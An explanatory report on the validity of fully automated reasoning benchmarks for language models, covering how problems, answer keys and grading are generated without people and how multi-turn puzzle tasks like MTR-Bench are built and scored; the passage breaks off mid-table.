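# The validity of fully automated benchmarks for language model reasoning

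## What is a fully automated reasoning benchmark, and what would make it valid?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing language models. It consists of a set of problems, a rule for marking the responses, and a score that summarizes the marks. The score of a reasoning benchmark should show how well a model draws conclusions from the information it is given, rather than how much it remembers. Traditionally, people wrote the problems and worked out the answers. In a fully automated benchmark, programs and models generate, run and grade the problems, and no person checks individual problems or answers. In a human-validated benchmark, people have individually checked at least a sample of the problems, answers or grades.

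Automation saves a lot of labour, but because nobody has looked at the problems, it is harder to say what a score of 80% measures.

### From an ability to a score

A reasoning benchmark might include this logic puzzle: Ada, Ben and Cleo own a cat, a dog and a fish, one each. Ben owns the dog, and Ada does not own the cat. Who owns the cat? The puzzle and whatever a grader needs to mark it make up an item. The stored answer, "Cleo", is the item's answer key.

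To build a benchmark of such puzzles, someone first decides that it will measure deduction and that puzzles about pets are a fair way to measure it. Automation has changed this stage the least. In *AutoBencher* (2024), an early automated system, a model proposed the topics to test, but people still judged which mathematics and safety topics to keep.

The next step is writing the items. Eight graduate students did this for *ML-Bench* (2023), a test of programming tasks from public code repositories. They spent roughly five to ten hours on each repository and could use GPT-4 for help, and a second person reviewed the result. In a fully automated benchmark, a generator does this work. The generator can be a program that fills a template with names, pets and clues, or a language model that writes the text. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*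 (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), one model writes multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters and a second model checks them.

A human author sets the answer key by solving the puzzle, and a careful one asks a colleague to solve it too. Software can also compute the key. For example, if a puzzle matches three pets to three people, a solver tries all six possible matches and keeps the one that fits the clues. Even when a language model writes the puzzles, a program can still compute the answers. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a set of pattern-finding puzzles, has a model write each hidden rule as computer code, then runs the code to get the answers.

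Running the model takes little human work when each item is a single question, because a script can send the prompt and store the response. In multi-turn tasks, the model asks questions or makes moves before answering, so something has to respond to the model. This used to require a person, but a rule-based program can now do it.

Grading once required a person to read the answers. Now either a verifier or an LLM judge does it. A verifier is a program that checks an answer by rule, calculation, execution or proof checking. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's response. Its grading is reference-based if it sees the answer key and reference-free if it does not. A verifier that looks for an exact match with "Cleo" may reject the correct answer "It must be Cleo's cat". An LLM judge can handle such differences in phrasing, but it makes other errors.

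A model or program then filters the items, a job people used to do. It removes ambiguous and trivial items, and may also delete near-duplicates by measuring text similarity. Filtering for difficulty by keeping the items that strong models miss also tends to keep items with wrong answer keys. Islam and colleagues point out that a strong model is likely to answer such an item correctly and be marked wrong.

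Last, a script averages the marks, usually into the share of items correct. Someone has chosen how much each item counts, and that choice affects what the score measures. If a generator produces 900 easy puzzles and 100 hard ones and every item counts equally, the score mostly reflects performance on easy puzzles.

### Degrees of automation

Few benchmarks run all seven stages without people. Li, Bao and colleagues (2025) call their *MTR-Bench* framework for multi-turn puzzles fully automated, but people collected the seed tasks (existing problems from which new items derive), turned them into templates and confirmed how a model had sorted them. The pipeline of Ma and colleagues runs without human help only after people have picked 20 starting rules by hand. The most automated of the three, *OKBench* (2025), takes in the previous day's news and has a model write and validate questions about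 it.

Other projects are only partly automated. Islam and colleagues automated the question writing, but experts chose the textbooks, reviewed the list of topics and solved a sample of the finished questions, so the benchmark is human-validated. *MotiveBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about human motives, still relies on people to check and revise generated questions, and names full automation as a goal.

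The important distinction is between checking the template and checking each puzzle generated from it. Suppose a person carefully writes the pet template, and the generator then randomly draws two clues, "Ben owns the dog" and "Ben does not own the cat". The second clue adds nothing to the first, so either Ada or Cleo could own the cat. The puzzle therefore has more than one solution, even though the template is sound. Unless a program tests each puzzle for a unique solution, only someone reading this one would notice the fault.

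### Why builders automate

The most obvious reason to automate a benchmark is to save money and experts' time. One day's run of *OKBench* produced 2,350 questions for about $4.21 in model fees, $2.48 for writing them and $1.73 for validating them. The experts in the study by Islam and colleagues needed about 24 minutes to inspect each problem, so inspecting 2,350 questions would take them about 940 hours. Automated construction is not always this cheap. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, cost about $1,611 in model calls for 144 cases, or roughly $11 each. Four fifths of that went on building the graphs of linked information that the cases came from. The total covers only those 144 cases, which its builders chose from 720 candidates.

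Speed matters because fixed benchmarks can saturate. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and those models score near the highest result recorded on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Two possible causes are better models and contamination, which occurs when a model has been exposed to the test items, or to material that gives them away, in training or through search. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a survey of 52 reasoning benchmarks, concludes that it is generally unknown which of the two drives saturation.

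Generating new puzzles is meant to address both problems. When models have mastered or memorised one set, the generator can make another, with more people and pets if the puzzles need to be harder. *BeyondBench* (2025) contrasts this approach with fixed collections such as GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems.

There is little evidence so far that automation slows saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found little saturation in wholly synthetic benchmarks, but these were too new to judge. Expert-curated benchmarks held up better than others of similar age. Larger test sets also showed less saturation, which ought to favour machine-made items because they are easy to produce in bulk. But part of that result follows from the saturation index itself, which divides the gap between top models by a standard error that shrinks as the test grows. *StressEval* (2026) warns that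 fully automated pipelines raise throughput but may generate items that nobody can reliably answer.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability that the benchmark's builders say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure a person's height. Reasoning is a construct. The classic statement of construct validity is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), written after a committee of American psychologists had tried to specify what a test maker should investigate before publishing a test.

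Validity applies to an interpretation of a score. The American professional standards for testing define it as the support that evidence and theory give to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use (Shepard, 2016). Scores on the pet puzzles might therefore be good evidence that a model can solve small assignment puzzles, but poor evidence that it reasons well.

A test can be reliable but invalid. For example, a generator might produce 100 pet puzzles with a bug that makes the right answer always the person named last. Model A has learned to answer with the person named last. Model B works through the clues and gets about one puzzle in five wrong. The final column gives the scores after someone fixes the bug, so that the right answer is equally likely to be any of the three people.

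| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Model B | 80 | 81 | 79 | 80 |

The results in the first three columns are highly repeatable, but they rank the two models in the wrong order. Running the test more times or adding puzzles from the same generator would not fix this. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity. Automation makes repetition easy, which helps with random errors, but a bug in the generator is a systematic error.

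Poor reliability limits the validity anyone can demonstrate, because noise in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) shows that if a test's scores correlate only 0.40 with those from a second sitting, their correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed the square root of 0.40, about 0.63.

### Kinds of evidence for validity

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats the evaluation of AI systems as a problem of social-science measurement and describes several lenses for examining validity. Four are most relevant to reasoning benchmarks.

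Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's items represent the whole of the ability being tested. A "deduction" benchmark made up entirely of pet puzzles has little content validity, because it omits arguments with "if", "some" and "unless". Templates make this an easy mistake, since ten thousand items from one template still cover only one kind of problem.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same ability. If the pet puzzles and an established deduction test rank the same models in much the same order, that counts in favour of both. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes how this agreement can fail. A model might excel at "reasoning" over science questions but do badly at "reasoning" about inconsistencies in a story, and a user would not know which result to trust.

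Discriminant validity requires a benchmark's scores to agree less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. Scores on the pet puzzles, for example, should track scores on another deduction test more closely than scores on a trivia quiz. Existing benchmarks do poorly by this standard. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that reasoning benchmarks ranked models about as similarly to knowledge benchmarks as to one another. They caution that a single general ability may raise a model's scores on everything, and that their analysis does not remove this effect. They also found that whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing.

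A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores forecast something outside the test. For example, models that do well on the pet puzzles should later make fewer mistakes when drawing up a staff rota under a list of constraints.

### What 445 benchmarks offered as evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how far benchmark builders attend to any of this. The review started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read those, kept 445 and filled in a common questionnaire on each. For 46 of the articles, two reviewers worked separately, and their agreement averaged a middling 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review's percentages are therefore best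 read as approximate.

Reasoning was the most common general ability the reviewers singled out, at 18.5% of benchmarks. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Their codebook lists 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which puts the share slightly above half. Either way, contested definitions are common. In mathematics, for example, two teams can both claim to test mathematical reasoning and mean different things by it. Wallach and colleagues note that MATH's developers speak of problem-solving abilities, while FrontierMath's developers have in mind what AI might contribute to mathematical research.

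Models had generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks. LLM judges did some of the scoring in 17.1% and all of it in 3.1%, while 13.0% used human ratings at least in part. Exact matching of answers, the simplest kind of automated grading, appeared in 81.3%. These figures do not show how many benchmarks were automated from end to end. The review also stops at 2024, so it does not cover the systems of the past two years.

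Only 16.0% of the benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. More of them, 53.4%, presented evidence of construct validity, but the standard was lenient. For instance, it was enough to suggest that the benchmark's design better captured users' intentions. Roughly a third compared their results with those of other benchmarks of similar abilities, which is the minimum needed to claim convergent validity.

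### The chain behind a valid score

Suppose a model scores 80% on the pet puzzles and its developer says it is good at deduction. The score supports that claim only if four conditions hold. Each puzzle must have exactly one right answer, and the key must list it. The grading must be correct. The puzzles must be new to the model. Finally, success must require deduction, so that no shortcut such as "pick the last name" works as well.

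The argument for a benchmark's validity fails if any one of its claims is false, however strong the others are. For example, a puzzle can have a correct answer key but appear in the training data, or it can be new but easy to guess. The claims also have to be checked in different ways. For pet puzzles, a solver can determine whether an item is sound, and a verifier can determine most grades. Checking whether a puzzle is new requires access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

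Proving that an item is sound does not establish the last claim, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge about their own puzzles. In one puzzle, [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8], and the model must say what [5, 6] becomes. A model can answer [10, 12] either by finding the rule "double each number" or by fitting a needlessly complicated formula to the two examples. Ma and colleagues therefore make the model state its rule and have a second model classify the explanation, which brings an LLM judge back into a benchmark whose answers came from running code.

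## How are problems and answer keys generated without people?

Benchmark builders mostly use one of four methods to produce problems and answer keys without people. A program can generate a problem and calculate its answer. A model can translate a logical formula into English and back, with the original formula as the answer key. A model can also write questions and answers from a document or a description of the task. A search procedure can try many questions and keep those that meet a target, such as being hard for current models.

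### Puzzles that a program writes and solves

*RLVE* (2025) combines a template, a problem generator, a verifier and a difficulty setting. In a sorting task, for example, the setting controls the length of the list.

A program can choose the answer first and build the problem around it. For instance, it can pick x = 7 and then write 3x + 2 = 23. It can also generate a problem at random and run a solver to find the answer. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a solver for puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the task is to work out who is who.

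Suppose the generator draws these three statements:

- Ada: "Ben is a liar."
- Ben: "Cleo is a liar."
- Cleo: "Ada and Ben are both liars."

Let A mean "Ada is truthful", and likewise B and C. Ada is truthful exactly when her statement is true, which gives A ⇔ ¬B. (The sign ⇔ means that both sides are true or both are false, ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and".) The whole puzzle becomes one formula:

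(A ⇔ ¬B) ∧ (B ⇔ ¬C) ∧ (C ⇔ (¬A ∧ ¬B))

Each of the three people is either truthful or a liar, so the solver has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments to try. An assignment fails if a truthful person says something false or a liar says something true.

| Ada | Ben | Cleo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| truthful | truthful | truthful | Fails: Ada's statement is false |
| truthful | truthful | liar | Fails: Ada's statement is false |
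| truthful | liar | truthful | Fails: Cleo's statement is false |
| truthful | liar | liar | Fails: Ben's statement is true |
| liar | truthful | truthful | Fails: Ben's statement is false |
| liar | truthful | liar | Fits |
| liar | liar | truthful | Fails: Ada's statement is true |
| liar | liar | liar | Fails: Ada's statement is true |

Exactly one assignment fits, so the program keeps the puzzle and stores "only Ben is truthful" as the key. If Cleo had said "Ada is truthful", two assignments would fit, one with Ben as the only truthful person and one with Ben as the only liar. If Cleo had said "Ada is a liar", no assignment would fit. The program would discard both versions.

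A generator that chose the answer first would still need this check. If it started from "only Ben is truthful", it could give Cleo the line "Ada is truthful", which fits that answer but gives the puzzle a second solution.

Requiring a unique solution still leaves plenty of puzzles. Xie and colleagues put the number of distinct eight-person puzzles at about 10²⁴ and estimate from 100,000 random draws that about 30% have a unique solution. They make puzzles harder by adding people or by nesting more "and", "or" and "not" inside each statement. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) applies the same uniqueness rule, and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) still uses puzzles of this type with two to eight characters.

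The solver's guarantee covers the formula but not the English. Suppose the formula for Cleo's statement means "Ada and Ben are not both truthful", but a badly written template prints "Ada and Ben are both not truthful". The solver will find that Ada and Cleo are truthful and Ben is lying. But the printed puzzle is the one in the table, where all three roles are reversed, so a model that solved it correctly would get no credit. Someone who reads the template carefully once can catch this fault for every puzzle the template produces.

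### Puzzles with a model-written verifier

Puzzles from a template tend to sound alike. *AutoLogi* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gets more variety by starting from exam questions. GPT-4 selected 230 English and 123 Chinese questions from two collections of multiple-choice logic problems. For each question, a model extracts the background (the things to arrange) and the constraints on the arrangement. The puzzle omits the answer options, so the model under test must produce its own arrangement. One puzzle asks for the order of five railway stations, with clues such as Fuyi Station being immediately west of Huyao Station.

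Several orders may satisfy the clues, so grading against a single stored answer could reject correct ones. The answer key is therefore a verifier, a program that tests any proposed order against every clue. A model writes the verifier and a second program that runs it on every possible order. Five stations have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. If none of them passes, or the code crashes, the model tries again. This check found no solution for 23% of the first Chinese puzzles.

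Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that having a solution is necessary but not sufficient for a puzzle to be sound. If the model confuses east and west while writing the verifier, and all the clues are about direction and adjacency, the search will still find solutions, but they will be mirror images of the right ones. The puzzle will enter the benchmark with a verifier that rejects correct answers.

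Much newer models make related mistakes. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined verifiers written by AI agents, mostly running GPT-6 Astra, and traced failures to checks that the task did not justify. Some agents had tested their verifiers only on solutions that those checks allowed. The analysis covered selected failures, so it does not show how common such failures are.

Zhu and colleagues vary the difficulty by removing constraints or having a model add them. They track the share of possible arrangements that are valid, which is also the chance of guessing correctly. In the earlier pet puzzle, Ben owns the dog and Ada does not own the cat, so only one of the six possible matches fits, a share of 1/6. Without the clue about Ada, two matches fit and the share rises to 1/3. All eight models they tested did worse as the number of constraints rose and this share fell, which is good evidence that the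 adjustment works. Adjusting the puzzles also expanded the benchmark from 206 to 1,575 English puzzles and from 139 to 883 Chinese puzzles.

### From formula to English and back

Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, test whether a model preserves meaning when it translates between logic and English. Their benchmark, AutoEval, generates logical formulas from a grammar, a set of replacement rules. The program starts with a symbol S and replaces it with (S ∧ S), (S ∨ S), (¬S) or a variable, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". It repeats this for each new S until none remains.

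The software might generate the formula p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₁, where p₁ stands for "it is raining today" and p₂ for "it was sunny yesterday". The model under test describes this formula in English. The software then clears the conversation, gives the same model only its description and the vocabulary, and prompts it for a formula. The model might return p₁ ∧ p₂. A theorem prover confirms that this is equivalent to the original, so the model passes even though its formula is shorter. Scripts also check that the model has not copied the formula into its description.

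The original formula is the answer key, and nobody has to judge the English. Karia and colleagues used this method to produce about 85,000 distinct examples in logic and in regular expressions (patterns for matching text). They set difficulty mainly by the number of operators.

A failed round trip does not show which of the two translations was wrong, and a round trip can succeed despite two errors if they cancel out. Suppose the formula means "if it is raining, the road is wet", but the model writes "It is raining if the road is wet", which reverses the condition. If it misreads "if" in the same way when translating back, it recovers the original formula and passes.

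Karia and colleagues estimate the probability of such a false pass as:

(1 − p_I) × (1 − p_A) × p_H

Here p_I is the probability that the model describes the formula correctly, p_A is the probability that it correctly translates a description back into a formula, and p_H is the probability that it arrives at an equivalent formula despite a wrong description. With p_I and p_A at 0.9 and p_H at 0.1, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. That figure is reassuring only if errors in the two translations are largely unrelated, but AutoEval uses the same model for both. If the model misread every wrong description in a way that restored the original meaning, 10% of all round trips would pass despite a wrong description.

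A round trip that begins with English can also miss omissions in the first translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model turn each of 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into a formula, the formula into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then compared the two formulas. If the model drops a condition in the first translation, the condition is missing from both formulas, so they agree. AutoEval would normally catch the same omission because it has the original formula to compare with.

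Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat agreement between formulas as necessary but not sufficient. When a separate language model compared each original rule with its reconstruction, it flagged about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed. That model also makes mistakes, so the figure is rough. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) argues more generally that no automated system can confirm with high certainty that a translation from English into a formal statement is correct. A proof checker can verify a proof of the formal statement, but not whether the statement means the same thing as the English.

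Amrollahi and colleagues describe AutoEval as a test of translation. A model can pass without drawing any new conclusion from the formula, so a high score is weak evidence that it can reason deductively.

### Questions that a model writes from documents

Much of what people reason about has no convenient formula, but a model can still write questions about it. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) explains that a model given a source document can write questions it could not answer without it. The model under test sees only the question.

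*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that generates questions and answers from documents. Software converts the documents to formatted plain text and splits them into passages, and a model summarizes each document. Several models then receive the summary and one or more passages, and write questions, answers and supporting quotations. The prompt specifies question types and difficulty levels.

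The first filter compares each quotation with the passage. It gives an exact match a score of 1 and a near match somewhat less, averages the scores for each question, and keeps the question if the average exceeds 0.85. This establishes that the quotations come from the document, but not that they support the answer. For example, if a document reads "The committee rejected the bridge and approved the tunnel," a model could write the question "Which project did the committee approve?", give "the bridge" as the answer, and quote the whole sentence. The quotation would score 1, so the filter would keep the question despite its wrong answer.

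The second filter removes repeated questions. Software turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups questions that are nearly the same, keeps one from each group and weights it by the size of the group. If the models wrote twelve versions of a question about a date, the version kept counts twelve times as much as a question written only once, so the score depends partly on which questions the models tend to repeat.

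Shashidhar and colleagues also found some tension between validity and variety in the generated questions. Human raters judged about 85% of the filtered questions valid on average. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 96% but often wrote routine questions. Qwen2.5 32B wrote a more varied set with slightly lower validity. DeepSeek V3 did well on both, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

### Questions that a model writes from a task description

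*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchMaker, which generates problems from a description of the ability to test and the question format, without needing any documents. A model first lists attributes to vary and ways to make questions harder. It then writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer, checking its work at each step and starting again if it finds an error. It produces several candidates at a time and keeps the one that adds the most variety.

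Next, the same model answers the finished question T times without seeing the key. BenchMaker uses the results to estimate difficulty:

γ = (number of answers that differ from the key) / T

If four answers out of ten differ, γ is 0.4. This predicts difficulty better than asking the model how hard a question is. On a language-understanding task, γ had a correlation of 0.415 with the error rates of a panel of models, compared with 0.089 for the model's own ratings. BenchMaker then shows the model its hardest questions so far and asks for harder ones.

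The repeated answers also help check the key. If the most common answer differs from the key, the model compares the reasoning behind each and chooses between them. This can catch an occasional error, but no outside source verifies the choice. If the model makes the same error consistently, it may write a wrong key and then give the same wrong answer all ten times. BenchMaker would then record γ = 0 and treat the item as easy and sound. Yuan and colleagues report that the keys are slightly less accurate than those of human-made benchmarks.

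### Searching for questions that meet a target

The remaining method treats benchmark construction as an optimization problem. A builder states what a good benchmark would look like, turns that into a number and has software search for questions that raise it. *AutoBencher* uses three measures for its tests of knowledge and mathematics:

- Difficulty is 1 minus the accuracy of the best model.
- Separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean.
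- Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from existing benchmarks.

If three models score 90%, 60% and 30%, difficulty is 0.1 and separability is 0.2. If older benchmarks predict the order of the models perfectly, novelty is 0. AutoBencher looks for topics with a high value of

novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

where β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each term. It considers only topics on a list of important ones.

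The search proceeds in rounds. A model proposes topics and writes a small set of questions on each, and another model answers them. The proposing model is given the resulting accuracies before it suggests more topics. Scores of 90% on the Second World War and 70% on the history of science, for example, would favour topics closer to the history of science. The rounds use only accuracy, because the other two measures would require running every model in every round.

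Like filtering for difficulty, this search tends to select questions with wrong keys. If a model really gets 80% of questions right on each of two topics, but 15% of the keys on one topic are wrong, its measured accuracy on that topic drops to about 68%, so the search favours it. Key errors that scramble the models' ranking can also raise novelty.

AutoBencher protects its answer keys mainly by giving the question writer information that the tested model lacks. For factual questions, this is a Wikipedia article. For mathematics, the writer produces each question along with code whose output is the answer key. For example, when it asks for the derivative of cos(x), it also writes a short program that returns −sin(x). The key is very likely to be right as long as the code and the question describe the same problem.

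Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, aim for novelty in the questions themselves, so they can measure it without running any models. They represent each programming problem by its embedding. If p(x) describes how the existing problems are spread over the space of embeddings, and q(x) does the same for the new ones, then

Novelty = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] dx

Diversity = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx

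Novelty is high when the new problems lie where the old set had few. Diversity is high when a set is widely spread out. (The first quantity is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the second as entropy.)

A simplified example with two kinds of problem shows the difference between novelty and diversity. Suppose 80% of the old problems are about lists and 20% are about graphs. A new set with the proportions reversed has a novelty of 0.83, but its diversity is 0.50, the same as the old set's. An even mixture has a higher diversity, 0.69, but a novelty of only 0.22.

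In practice nobody knows p and q exactly, so Garg and colleagues estimate both measures from distances between neighbouring problems. They estimate novelty as

(d/m) × Σ log(νᵢ / ρᵢ) + log(n / (m − 1))

where n and m are the numbers of old and new problems and d is the number of dimensions. For each new problem i, νᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest old problem and ρᵢ the distance to its k-th nearest new one, with k usually around 4. New problems that sit close to one another but far from the old set therefore score highly.

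InfoSynth starts with existing Python exercises. A model either combines several of them or rewrites one in easier, similar and harder versions. Software keeps the two of every three new problems that least resemble those already collected. The model then writes a solution and a set of tests for each problem. Software runs the solution against the tests, reports any failures to the model and lets it revise the solution and the tests. The benchmark excludes problems whose solutions never pass.

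Passing the tests shows that the solution agrees with them, but the same model wrote both. Both may rely on an assumption that the question doesn't state, such as what to return for an empty list. To address this, InfoSynth has the model rewrite the question to fit the tests. Garg and colleagues checked 100 problems from each of six sets by hand and found 96% to 98% correct.

Garg and colleagues also found a trade-off between difficulty and variety. When they asked only for harder versions, most models' scores fell by 8% to 15% compared with the original exercises, but the problems covered fewer topics. When they kept the least similar problems, the questions were more varied but easier. They explain that the generator struggles to write hard problems that differ greatly from its starting examples.

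### Why certainty about the key tends to cost breadth

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What supports the key | What sets difficulty | Range of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and solver | The solver tries every possibility | Size and structure of the problem | One problem type per generator |
| Model-written verifier | At least one arrangement passes | Number and tightness of constraints | Arrangement puzzles in many settings |
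| Formula to English and back | The key is the original formula | Number of operators | Translation of formal expressions |
| Questions from documents | Quotations match the source | Instructions in the prompt | Whatever the documents allow |
| Questions from a task description | The model's repeated answers | The model's own errors | Whatever the description can specify |
| Search | Documents or running code | Tested models' errors or requests for harder versions | Depends on the topics or starting problems |

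A program can guarantee that an answer is correct only if someone has stated the problem in a form it can compute with. This is easy for a logic puzzle about three people who each always lie or always tell the truth, but much harder for a question such as whether a witness's account explains the evidence.

A program can always decide whether two formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" are equivalent, because it can try every combination of true and false. First-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", can express far more, but no program can decide equivalence for every pair of its formulas. Karia and colleagues therefore had to impose a time limit, which 0.66% of their results reached.

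Builders can cover more kinds of problems without losing certainty about the answers by writing more generators. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100, for subjects from algebra and geometry to graph theory and games. *ArgGYM* (2026) covers defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, one may conclude that a bird can probably fly, then learn that it is a penguin. The software checks that each puzzle calls for the intended kind of reasoning and then computes the answer. But each new problem type needs its own program, so people still have to do work for each type, though not for each item.

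Using a model makes it much easier to generate varied problems, but the answer key then depends on the model reading each problem correctly. AutoLogi varies its settings this way, at the risk that a verifier encodes a clue incorrectly. YourBench can cover almost any document, but its filters provide correspondingly weaker evidence that the answer key is correct.

The same choice affects what difficulty means. A program can count the people or operators in a puzzle exactly, but a longer puzzle is not always harder. ArgGYM describes its fifteen settings as "structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". Error rates are closer to what people mean by difficulty, but they depend on which models are tested and rise when the answer keys are wrong.

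Model-written questions can also cover many topics without testing many kinds of reasoning. Questions about law, medicine and sport may all require a model only to recall one sentence, and a filter that keeps only questions with a supporting quotation favours questions of that kind. Measuring diversity by the distance between embeddings does not solve the problem, because a liar puzzle about spies and one about monks may lie far apart even though the same eight-row truth table solves both.

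## How are multi-turn reasoning tasks built and run automatically?

In some multi-turn benchmarks, a program follows fixed rules to answer the model's questions and respond to its moves. The program's replies are as accurate as its code, but it can read only messages in a set format. In other benchmarks, a language model plays a human user. It can hold an ordinary conversation but may not behave as a person would.

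### The programs that run MTR-Bench

MTR-Bench, the puzzle benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses the rule-based approach. It has 40 tasks, each with 30 items at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 3,600. Three programs handle every item.

The generator creates the problem:

p, s = P(t, n, gₙ)

Here t is the task's template, n sets the difficulty, and gₙ denotes the parameters for that difficulty. The generator P returns the problem text p and the objective s, the state that counts as success. In a code-breaking game, s is the hidden code.

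The monitor replies to the model:

(mᵢ, sᵢ) = M(t, qᵢ, sᵢ₋₁, s, I)

On turn i, the monitor M reads the model's message qᵢ and the state of the game after the previous turn, sᵢ₋₁. It returns a reply mᵢ and the new state sᵢ. The game ends when the new state matches the objective or the model has used all I turns.

The evaluator scores the finished game:

e = E(t, {(q₁, m₁), …, (q_T, m_T)})

It reads the messages and replies from all T turns. Its main measure is accuracy, the share of games the model wins. It also records the invalid rate, the share of interactions that break the format or the rules. To compare the efficiency of two models, it counts how often one needed fewer turns than the other in games both won. A language model separately counts how often the tested models plan or check their work, but accuracy does not depend on that count.

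The 40 tasks fall into four classes of ten:

- **Information probing.** The hidden answer stays the same while the model asks about it, as in Find the Impostors, described below.
- **Dynamic adaptation.** The answer changes after every wrong guess. In Password Breaker, the program adds the digits of the guess to those of the password without carrying. In base 2, a password of 5 (101) and a guess of 3 (011) give 110, or 6. The program then shifts the result into the permitted range, and if that range is 1 to 10, the new password is 7.
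- **State operation.** The model has to find out how its controls work. In Maze Navigation, the program may have secretly swapped left with right or up with down.
- **Strategic gaming.** The model plays against an opponent. In Knight Battle, each side has one chess knight and tries to capture the other or reach a target square.

### One game of Find the Impostors

In this game, between n/3 and 2n/3 of the n players are impostors and the rest are crewmates. On each turn the model can name three players, and the monitor replies 0 if most of them are impostors and 1 if most are crewmates. When the model is ready, it submits a list of all the impostors.

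Suppose there are six players and the first four are impostors. The program stores this as the string 000011, with 0 for an impostor and 1 for a crewmate. The rules allow two, three or four impostors, so there are 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 possible strings. A model that eliminates possibilities carefully might play as follows.

| Turn | Players named | Reply | Strings still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 25 |
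| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Final answer: 1, 2, 3, 4 | Correct | |

After turn 4, the impostors could be 1-2-3-4, 1-2-3-5, 1-3-4 or 2-3-4. Player 6 is a crewmate in all four cases, so a reply of 0 on turn 5 means that players 1 and 4 are both impostors. That leaves 1-2-3-4 and 1-3-4, and the query on turn 6 settles whether player 2 is an impostor.

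Li and colleagues present the game as a test of inductive reasoning, or drawing general conclusions from particular observations, though they acknowledge that most tasks need a combination of skills. But each step in the table is a deduction that rules out strings inconsistent with a reply.

The template also contains a mistake in its sample game. Players 1 to 4 are the impostors, yet the reply to a query about players 3, 4 and 5 is 1. Two of those three are impostors, so the reply should be 0. The monitor's code follows the written rules, so a model that learns the rules from the sample may misread the replies. The sample appears in the prompt for all 90 items of this game.

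### How a turn limit caps the score

Li and colleagues ran the benchmark with limits of 5, 10 and 15 turns, and their main results average the three. In the game above, a model with only five turns would have had to answer on turn 5, when four strings were still possible, so even a perfect player would often lose.

This report uses the rules and code published by Li and colleagues to calculate how many hidden strings a strategy can identify. The player must keep one of the T turns for the answer, which leaves T − 1 replies, each either 0 or 1. Those replies can form at most 2^(T−1) different sequences, and the player can give only one answer after each sequence, so a strategy can identify at most 2^(T−1) hidden strings. The limit is 16 strings in 5 turns, 512 in 10 and 16,384 in 15. Guessing early does not raise it, because a wrong guess rules out only one string.

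If all 64 strings of length six were allowed, five turns would cover a quarter of them. The limits on the number of impostors reduce the 64 strings to 50, and the generator is equally likely to choose any of these. The best possible success rate is therefore 16/50, or 32%. The same method gives these ceilings for the three difficulty levels:

| Players | Possible strings | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | Average |
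|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (easy) | 50 | 32% | 100% | 100% | 77% |
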